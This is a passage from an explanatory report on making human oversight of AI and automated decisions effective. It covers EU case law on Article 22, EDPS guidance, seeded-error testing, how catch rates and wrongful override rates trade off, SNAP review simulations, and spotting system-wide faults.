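Having an employee sign off each decision may not exempt an organisation from this rule. The main ruling on this is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), in which the EU's Court of Justice considered credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA. Banks made the lending decisions, but a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", so the court treated the score itself as the decision, according to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023). Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that human involvement at the banks made no difference because staff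 were following the scores. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, according to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows.

Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed amending it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early draft from the member states appeared to drop that amendment. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the member states agreed on their position in October 2026, before negotiations on the final text.

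In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, lists common assumptions about human oversight that it considers mistaken. They include the beliefs that automation leaves human judgement unaffected, that reviewers have real authority to disagree, that people and machines together do better than either alone, and that oversight can make up for a poor system. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: reviewers need a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to use their power, and intentions that fit the role.

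The EDPS also cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove rubber-stamping, because a perfect reviewer will agree 97% of the time with a system that is right 97% of the time.

### Green's critique and the replies

Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Green claimed that people mostly cannot do what these rules expect of them, and that the rules therefore legitimise faulty or controversial tools. An agency can cite the human overseer as a reason to adopt a tool, and the agency and vendor can blame that person when the tool fails. Green proposed that, before adopting a tool, agencies show that it is appropriate and that evidence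 supports the planned oversight, and then seek public approval.

Omnilert defended the Kenwood alert by saying its system had worked as designed when it forwarded a possible threat for human review. That defence fits the second claim. By that reasoning, the software could flag almost anything without being at fault.

The EDPS largely accepts the warning about legitimacy. It wants authorities to ban systems that violate fundamental rights, not assign people to supervise them. But it keeps human oversight as one protection among several. It describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to assume from the start that reviewers will make mistakes or have the wrong incentives. Agencies would rotate reviewers, involve several people in decisions, publish test results and let affected people go to court. Laux's proposal answers part of Green's objection because it doesn't depend on any one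 reviewer being reliable.

The better reply to Green's first claim is that some reviewers do well. In the Colorado trial, child-welfare teams with a risk score made better decisions about whom to investigate, though they also had the caller's account and time to discuss it. People's ability to oversee an algorithm therefore depends on the task and the conditions, so an agency has to test its own reviewers. Green is still right to demand evidence in advance, and an agency cannot provide it without measuring how often its reviewers catch errors.

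### Data age, source and wording

Showing the date and source beside each important fact helps reviewers spot outdated records. For the Minab building, the useful date would have been when someone last confirmed its use, because a recent approval date could have reflected another check against the same old data. Officials reportedly ignored warnings about old data before the Minab strike, so a stronger design would block approval until someone had reconfirmed any fact older than a set limit. The limit should depend on how quickly the fact can change and how much harm a mistake would do.

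The wording of a flag can also mislead. "Person with a weapon" is a conclusion, whereas "gun-like shape near right hand, one camera, nobody has confirmed a gun" describes what the detector found. A facial recognition result could give the size of the database, the scores of the next candidates and a note that the score is not the probability that the images show the same person. There is fairly good evidence that wording matters, since a "same person" label made volunteers in the face-matching experiment accept a weaker resemblance.

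Adding an explanation is less reliable. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with advice from a machine-learning system. Their choices became significantly less accurate when the advice was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The EDPS also cites research in which simple explanations of difficult tasks reduced over-reliance. These results may differ because an explanation helps if it makes the answer easier to check and does harm if it only makes the answer sound more convincing. For example, a reviewer would know where to look after reading "Income entered as $1,400, pay stub shows $1,900" but not after reading "High risk because of income pattern."

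The guide also suggests having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's answer, but this had mixed results in the experiments on doctors.

### Independent evidence before irreversible action

A second reviewer is supposed to catch what the first missed. The EDPS distinguishes two forms of second review. In a sequential check, the second reviewer sees the first decision and confirms or challenges it. In a parallel check, both reviewers judge separately, so the first decision cannot influence the second.

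Even parallel checks overlap. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software security, draws on a 1985 model by Eckhardt and Lee that explains why. Some cases are hard for everybody, so two people who never speak to each other will still tend to miss the same ones. In Ghanem's version, the chance that an error gets past two checks is:

chance of escape = (average miss rate 1 × average miss rate 2) + covariance

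The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for one check are also hard for the other. Suppose half of an AI system's errors are easy and reviewers catch 95% of them, while half are hard and reviewers catch 35%. Each reviewer then catches 65% on average. If misses were independent, two reviewers would let through 0.35 × 0.35, or about 12% of errors. Instead, they let through 0.25% of the easy errors and 42.25% of the hard ones, so they miss about 21% of all errors, and nearly all of those are hard.

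New evidence can make a hard case easy. A bank record would have cleared Angela Lipps more reliably than a third and fourth person studying her photograph. An organisation should therefore require at least one piece of evidence from outside the detector's data before anyone takes a step that is hard to undo, such as an arrest, a missile strike or a demand to repay a year's benefits.

Emergencies don't always allow time to gather further evidence. Staff can then choose the most reversible action that still deals with the danger. A school that receives a gun alert can immediately lock its doors and phone the safety office, and it loses a few minutes of teaching if the alert is false. A rule that requires further evidence before staff act should also state what happens if none turns up. If the action goes ahead by default, the rule only delays it.

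### Sending corrections to everyone

At Kenwood, the people who acted never saw the cancellation, and at Minab, the analyst's note apparently never reached the target developers. Someone in each organisation knew the original claim was wrong, but the organisations also needed a way to withdraw it everywhere it had been sent.

A workable design gives every flag a number and a live status page. Staff forward a link to the page instead of a screenshot, so anyone who opens it can see whether the flag still stands. The system records everyone who received the flag, sends corrections to all of them, including people outside the organisation, and asks them to confirm receipt. Anyone about to act on a flag has to check its status first, because they may have heard about it by telephone instead of through the link.

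The correction must also reach the record that produced the error, such as the Minab target database. These recommendations are based on incidents, but an organisation can easily test them by issuing a harmless practice flag, cancelling it and counting how many recipients know it was cancelled ten minutes later.

### Time and authority to refuse

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives a simple condition for a review to be possible at all:

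number of outputs × time needed for each ≤ reviewers' available time

Suppose a detector sends 510 flags a day and a proper check takes five minutes. Checking every flag would take 42.5 hours. Four reviewers working seven hours each have 28 hours, so they must leave about a third of the flags unread or spend a little over three minutes on each. Their manager may never notice that checks are being shortened, because reviewers tick the same form however long they spend.

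The best evidence that shorter checks are worse comes from patent offices. Naito cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions gave them fewer hours for each application. They then searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

Hiring may not keep up if the volume grows quickly. If reviewers are already at capacity and the work grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff is enough for about 2.6 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3). Naito therefore proposes limiting how much material enters review. The paper is theoretical and concerns places where anyone can submit material, such as patent offices. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the number in the previous month, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. A hospital with a stable number of patients has a better chance of keeping up. An organisation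 that sets its own detector's threshold can also reduce flags, but it will then miss more real cases.

Giving reviewers time helps little if they are afraid to disagree with the system. The EDPS describes a Polish system that sorted unemployed people into three categories between 2014 and 2019. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but targets rewarded them for the number they issued.

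An experiment by the European Commission's research centre suggests that incentives can influence reviewers even without an explicit order. In it, 1,400 professionals worked on hiring or lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias and others with recommendations from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Employers who want reviewers to refuse bad outputs therefore have to judge the reviewers on accuracy as well as speed. They also need to let reviewers answer "cannot tell" and give them more time or another person to consult when they do.

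### Checking unflagged cases and hearing appeals

Reviewers who see only flagged cases cannot discover what the detector misses, so somebody has to check a random sample of the unflagged cases too, as the Dutch benefit model showed. America's food-benefit programme already has such a check. Every month, states draw a random sample from all households that receive benefits, and auditors re-examine their files, interview them again and collect new information. The new interviews are the most valuable part, because auditors who only reread the file would repeat any error in it.

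The EDPS points out that sampling usually finds errors after the harm has happened, and that a small sample can miss an error that affects one group. Agencies can reduce the second problem by sampling more heavily from smaller groups and from cases where the system is uncertain, then weighting the results so that the totals still represent everyone.

Appeals are meant to catch errors that only the affected person can see. Robert Dillon knew about his scar, and a parent knows why the nursery is far from home. But people can correct a mistake only if they know what the system assumed about them. The GDPR gives people subject to decisions under Article 22 a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the AI Act will add a right to an explanation for certain decisions. A general description of a risk model would not have helped the Dutch parents much, because they needed to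 know that their nursery's invoice seemed to lack a signature.

People should be able to appeal before they are harmed, wherever the timetable allows, because an appeal cannot protect someone the police are already arresting. The reasons people give for appealing are more useful than the number of appeals, because ten complaints about the same form may point to a fault that staff can fix for thousands of people.

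### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

Airports have long used seeded errors. In Threat Image Projection, software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into luggage X-rays at unpredictable moments, and screeners learn at once whether they caught or missed each one. The EDPS recommends the technique to keep people alert when real threats are rare. The results can also be used to measure how often screeners catch the inserted weapons.

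To run a test, staff collect outputs whose correct answers they have established by other means. They alter some to make them wrong and leave others correct. They then mix both kinds into the normal queue so that reviewers can't tell them apart. They also make sure that no seeded output can lead to real action, such as a fake gun alert reaching the police. Afterwards they calculate the catch rate and the wrongful override rate.

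Suppose reviewers catch 130 of 200 seeded errors. The catch rate is 65%, and its approximate 95% interval is:

0.65 ± 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 200) = 0.65 ± 0.066

With 200 seeded errors, the true rate probably lies between about 58% and 72%. With only 50, the interval would run from about 52% to 78%, and halving the width of the 200-error interval would take 800. The calculation assumes 200 independent tests. If ten reviewers each saw the same 20 errors, the result would depend heavily on whether those 20 were easy, and the interval would be too narrow.

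The overall rate can hide important differences between types of error. If the 200 errors consisted of 100 false additions and 100 omissions, and reviewers caught 95 of the additions but only 35 of the omissions, the overall rate would still be 65%. An organisation that worries about omitted allergies needs the rate for omissions, which is 35%.

### Whether seeded errors resemble real ones

A seeded error is useful only if it is about as hard to catch as a real one. Test designers tend to plant mistakes they can think of, and a clumsy edit may stand out. Seeding can also make errors more common than usual, which may keep reviewers more alert than they normally are.

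An organisation can check the resemblance with a ratio that Ghanem proposes for software:

ratio = miss rate on the system's own errors ÷ miss rate on independently seeded errors

If the miss rate on real errors divided by the miss rate on seeded errors is 1, reviewers miss both kinds equally often. A ratio above 1 means the seeded test overstates how well they catch real errors. To find the miss rate on real errors, a separate team has to recheck a random sample of reviewed outputs with better evidence. If 3% of the AI's outputs are wrong, a sample of 2,000 will contain about 60 errors. If the ordinary reviewers missed 36 of those (60%) and 35% of the seeded errors, the ratio is about 1.7, and their catch rate on real errors is closer to 40% than to the 65% measured in the seeded test.

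This audit takes a lot of work, because the team has to check 2,000 outputs to find 60 errors. But an organisation could do it once a year and use seeded errors in between. It could reuse real mistakes from past audits and complaints as seeds, which is probably the easiest way to make them realistic. These seeds would still leave out any kind of error that nobody has discovered.

Ghanem reports that in a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 of the 63 flaws (86%) that the organisers had planted in software. They also found 18 real, previously unknown flaws. Nobody knows how many real flaws the systems missed, so the 86% rate may not apply to those.

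An attentive reviewer can catch a wrong answer that contradicts something on the screen. The Minab file contained no such contradiction, so a team could catch every ordinary seeded error and still approve it. To test for missing context, an organisation would have to plant a record that agrees with everything else in the file but is no longer true, then see whether anyone telephones the site or looks at a recent picture.

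### When review creates as many errors as it fixes

Reviewers' own mistakes can cancel out their successes. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 3% are wrong. A reviewer who catches 65% of the wrong outputs and wrongly overrides 2% of the correct ones would catch 195 errors and introduce 194.

| | Wrong AI outputs | Correct AI outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 300 | 9,700 |
| Reviewer overrides | 195 | 194 |
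| Reviewer accepts | 105 | 9,506 |

The reviewer fixes 195 errors and creates 194. Before the review there were 300 wrong results, and afterwards there are 299. An override rate of 2% sounds low, but it applies to 32 times as many outputs as the catch rate does. The break-even point is:

wrongful override rate = (0.03 × 0.65) ÷ 0.97 ≈ 2.01%

The reviewer also agreed with the AI on 96% of the outputs. Someone who overrode 389 outputs at random would have the same agreement rate but would fix only about 12 errors and create about 377 new ones. An auditor who looks only at the agreement rate cannot tell the two reviewers apart.

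The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but they rarely are. Fixing 195 errors while introducing 194 could be an excellent result if the AI's errors are wrongful arrests and the reviewer's are abandoned leads, but a terrible one if the reviewer's errors send patients with cancer home untreated. An organisation has to decide how many errors of one kind it would accept to avoid one of the other. The table also assumes that overriding a wrong answer produces the right one, which holds for yes-or-no questions but not for a diagnosis with many possibilities.

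A more accurate AI can make the same review harmful. If only 1% of the outputs were wrong and the reviewer's two rates stayed the same, the reviewer would fix 65 errors and create 198. The organisation should then review only the outputs that are more likely to be wrong, or make overrides more accurate.

One way to do the latter is to have a second person check only the overrides, using additional evidence. In the original example, that means checking 389 cases instead of 10,000. Suppose the second person upholds 95% of the justified overrides and reverses 80% of the unjustified ones. The two steps together then fix about 185 errors and create about 39. The second check should not be so burdensome that it discourages people from overriding, as requiring a supervisor's approval may have done for mandatory flags in Allegheny County.

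Measuring the wrongful override rate precisely takes many test items. If reviewers reject 4 of 200 correct outputs, the estimate is 2%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.8% to 5%. Across 9,700 correct outputs, that is about 75 to 490 new errors. A test with 200 seeded errors and 200 correct outputs could therefore leave an organisation unsure whether its review reduces errors overall.

### Reviewing food-benefit payments

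*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated how different ways of directing reviewers would affect errors in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the American food-benefit programme. From October 2027, states must pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment error rate, which counts both overpayments and underpayments, is 6% or more. Some states could owe hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

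A state can have an experienced worker recheck an application before paying. The simulation compared three ways to direct that work. In the first, a statistical model ranks households by their risk of error, and reviewers search chosen parts of the riskiest files, such as earned income. In the second, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies. In the third, which combines the first two, reviewers check the AI's flags first, starting with the riskiest households, then search files without flags.

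Chohlas-Wood used official data from 2024, in which auditors had recorded the errors they found and their causes. No language model read any files. The simulation assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors that leave a trace in the file, and that 80% of its flags would be right. It also assumed that reviewers would spend five minutes on each flag and have an 80% chance of fixing a real error. Searching part of a file without a flag would take them ten minutes and give them a 50% chance of fixing whatever was wrong there.

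These assumptions explain much of the result. A hundred flags take 500 minutes and lead to 64 corrections, or about 8 minutes per correction. If 20% of the searched sections contained an error, a hundred searches would take 1,000 minutes and correct 10 sections, or 100 minutes per correction.

The simulation covered 48 states and Washington, DC, of which 27 started at or above 6%. The combined method brought 26 of them below 6%, the risk model alone 25, and AI flags alone 19. Where both the combined method and the risk model succeeded, the risk model typically required about seven times as much reviewer time. The combined method still required less reviewer time in most places when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time.

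AI flags alone worked well in California but not in Massachusetts, where the error rate was still too high after the AI had flagged every error it could detect. If an applicant never mentions a second job, the file may contain no sign of it. Depending on how many such errors the AI could detect, flags alone succeeded in 14 to all 27 places. In the combined method, reviewers also did not search flagged files for other errors, so they could confirm a flag about rent and miss an unreported job.

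The study is a good reason to try AI flags, but it cannot show that they would work. The simulated reviewers always dismissed false flags without harm, so their wrongful override rate was zero. In the earlier example, a rate of 2% was enough to cancel the whole benefit. The simulation also left out delays and extra requests for documents, which did great harm in the Dutch scandal. Chohlas-Wood recommends pilots that would measure these effects and whether eligible households get the right amount.

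### Which outputs reach a reviewer

Many organisations cannot review everything, so they send people only the outputs on which the AI seems unsure. A good reviewer is no help with an error that never arrives:

overall catch rate = share of errors sent for review × reviewer's catch rate

Yorke tested how much a language model's labels depend on technical settings. GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics under eight configurations, which differed, for example, in whether the model gave its reasoning before the label. Accuracy against human coders' labels ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, yet about a quarter of the questions received different labels under different configurations.

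Yorke then applied one rule to all eight configurations, sending any output with a confidence score below 0.99 for review. The share sent ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. Under the default configuration, it was 36%, or 432 questions. The other 768 questions contained about 126 of the 365 errors, so even a perfect reviewer could have caught only 65% of the errors. A reviewer who caught 65% of the errors in the questions sent for review would have caught about 43% of all errors. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the rule sent only about 11 questions for review and left nearly all of the roughly 378 errors unchecked.

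Part of this difference comes from how the software extracted the score. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the software could read the score at a point before the final answer, so the number may not have measured confidence in that answer. The danger is still realistic, because an organisation could change a prompt to improve the answers without realising that it had almost switched off its human review. The study covered one model and one task, and no reviewers took part.

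Reviewing only the outputs on which several AI runs disagree would have missed other errors. On 191 questions, all eight configurations gave the same label, but the human coders had chosen a different one. Some of these may be coder mistakes or questions that fit two topics, but an organisation that reviewed only disagreements between runs would never check them. Excluding the disputed questions also raised the default configuration's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any labels, so a supplier could make a system look better by reporting only the cases on which its runs agreed.

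Yorke also examined 37 British and EU policy documents. Both sets call for testing and human oversight, but they do not consistently call for organisations to report how many outputs reach reviewers or which errors their procedures miss. An organisation can find out by sending reviewers a small random sample of outputs, regardless of score, and repeating this after every change to the model, prompt or threshold.

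### Patterns that no single reviewer can see

Even a reviewer who judges every case well sees too few cases to notice most changes in a system. Suppose an AI is wrong in 3% of cases overall, but a software update raises its error rate to 9% for one small group, such as families with two addresses. Fifty reviewers each handle ten of these families a month. Each reviewer will see an average of 0.9 errors a month in this group instead of 0.3. About three-quarters of the reviewers will see one error or none in a month, which could easily have happened before the update.

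The organisation handles 500 of these families. If someone established the right answer for each, the organisation would find about 45 errors instead of the usual 15. Chance would normally move the total by only about four in either direction, so the increase would be unmistakable.

To find recurring faults, the organisation has to record outcomes in a common form, including the type of error, the software version, the group or place affected and the reason for any override. If reviewers fix mistakes without recording them, the central office sees only a completed queue. Separating the results by camera, hospital or applicant group can reveal a fault that the overall average hides. However, an office that makes hundreds of these comparisons should expect some alarming results by chance and check them on new cases.

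Disagreements between reviewers and an AI aid are an early warning because staff can count them without knowing the right answers. A hospital could detect a failing aid like the one in the heart-sound experiment within a day by pooling the answers physicians gave before seeing the aid's labels and comparing them with those labels. A rise in disagreements is a reason to investigate, but it does not identify the cause, since the reviewers or the patients may have changed.

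Pooling cannot reveal errors that every reviewer accepts. If fifty reviewers use the same outdated database, they will miss the same errors and the total will look reassuring. The organisation therefore also needs the random rechecks with new evidence, the seeded errors and the complaints. Unlike a reviewer with one file, it can investigate a common cause, for instance by comparing results before and after an update or asking the supplier for the training data.

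Somebody must then have the power to act on the whole system. A reviewer can reject one output, but if the other 49 reviewers see the same fault, the organisation has to change the threshold, correct the data or stop using the tool. Yorke suggests recording in advance who is responsible for the assessment and what would trigger further action. The AI Act will require organisations to suspend a high-risk system under certain conditions. They can do this promptly only if someone is watching the combined results.
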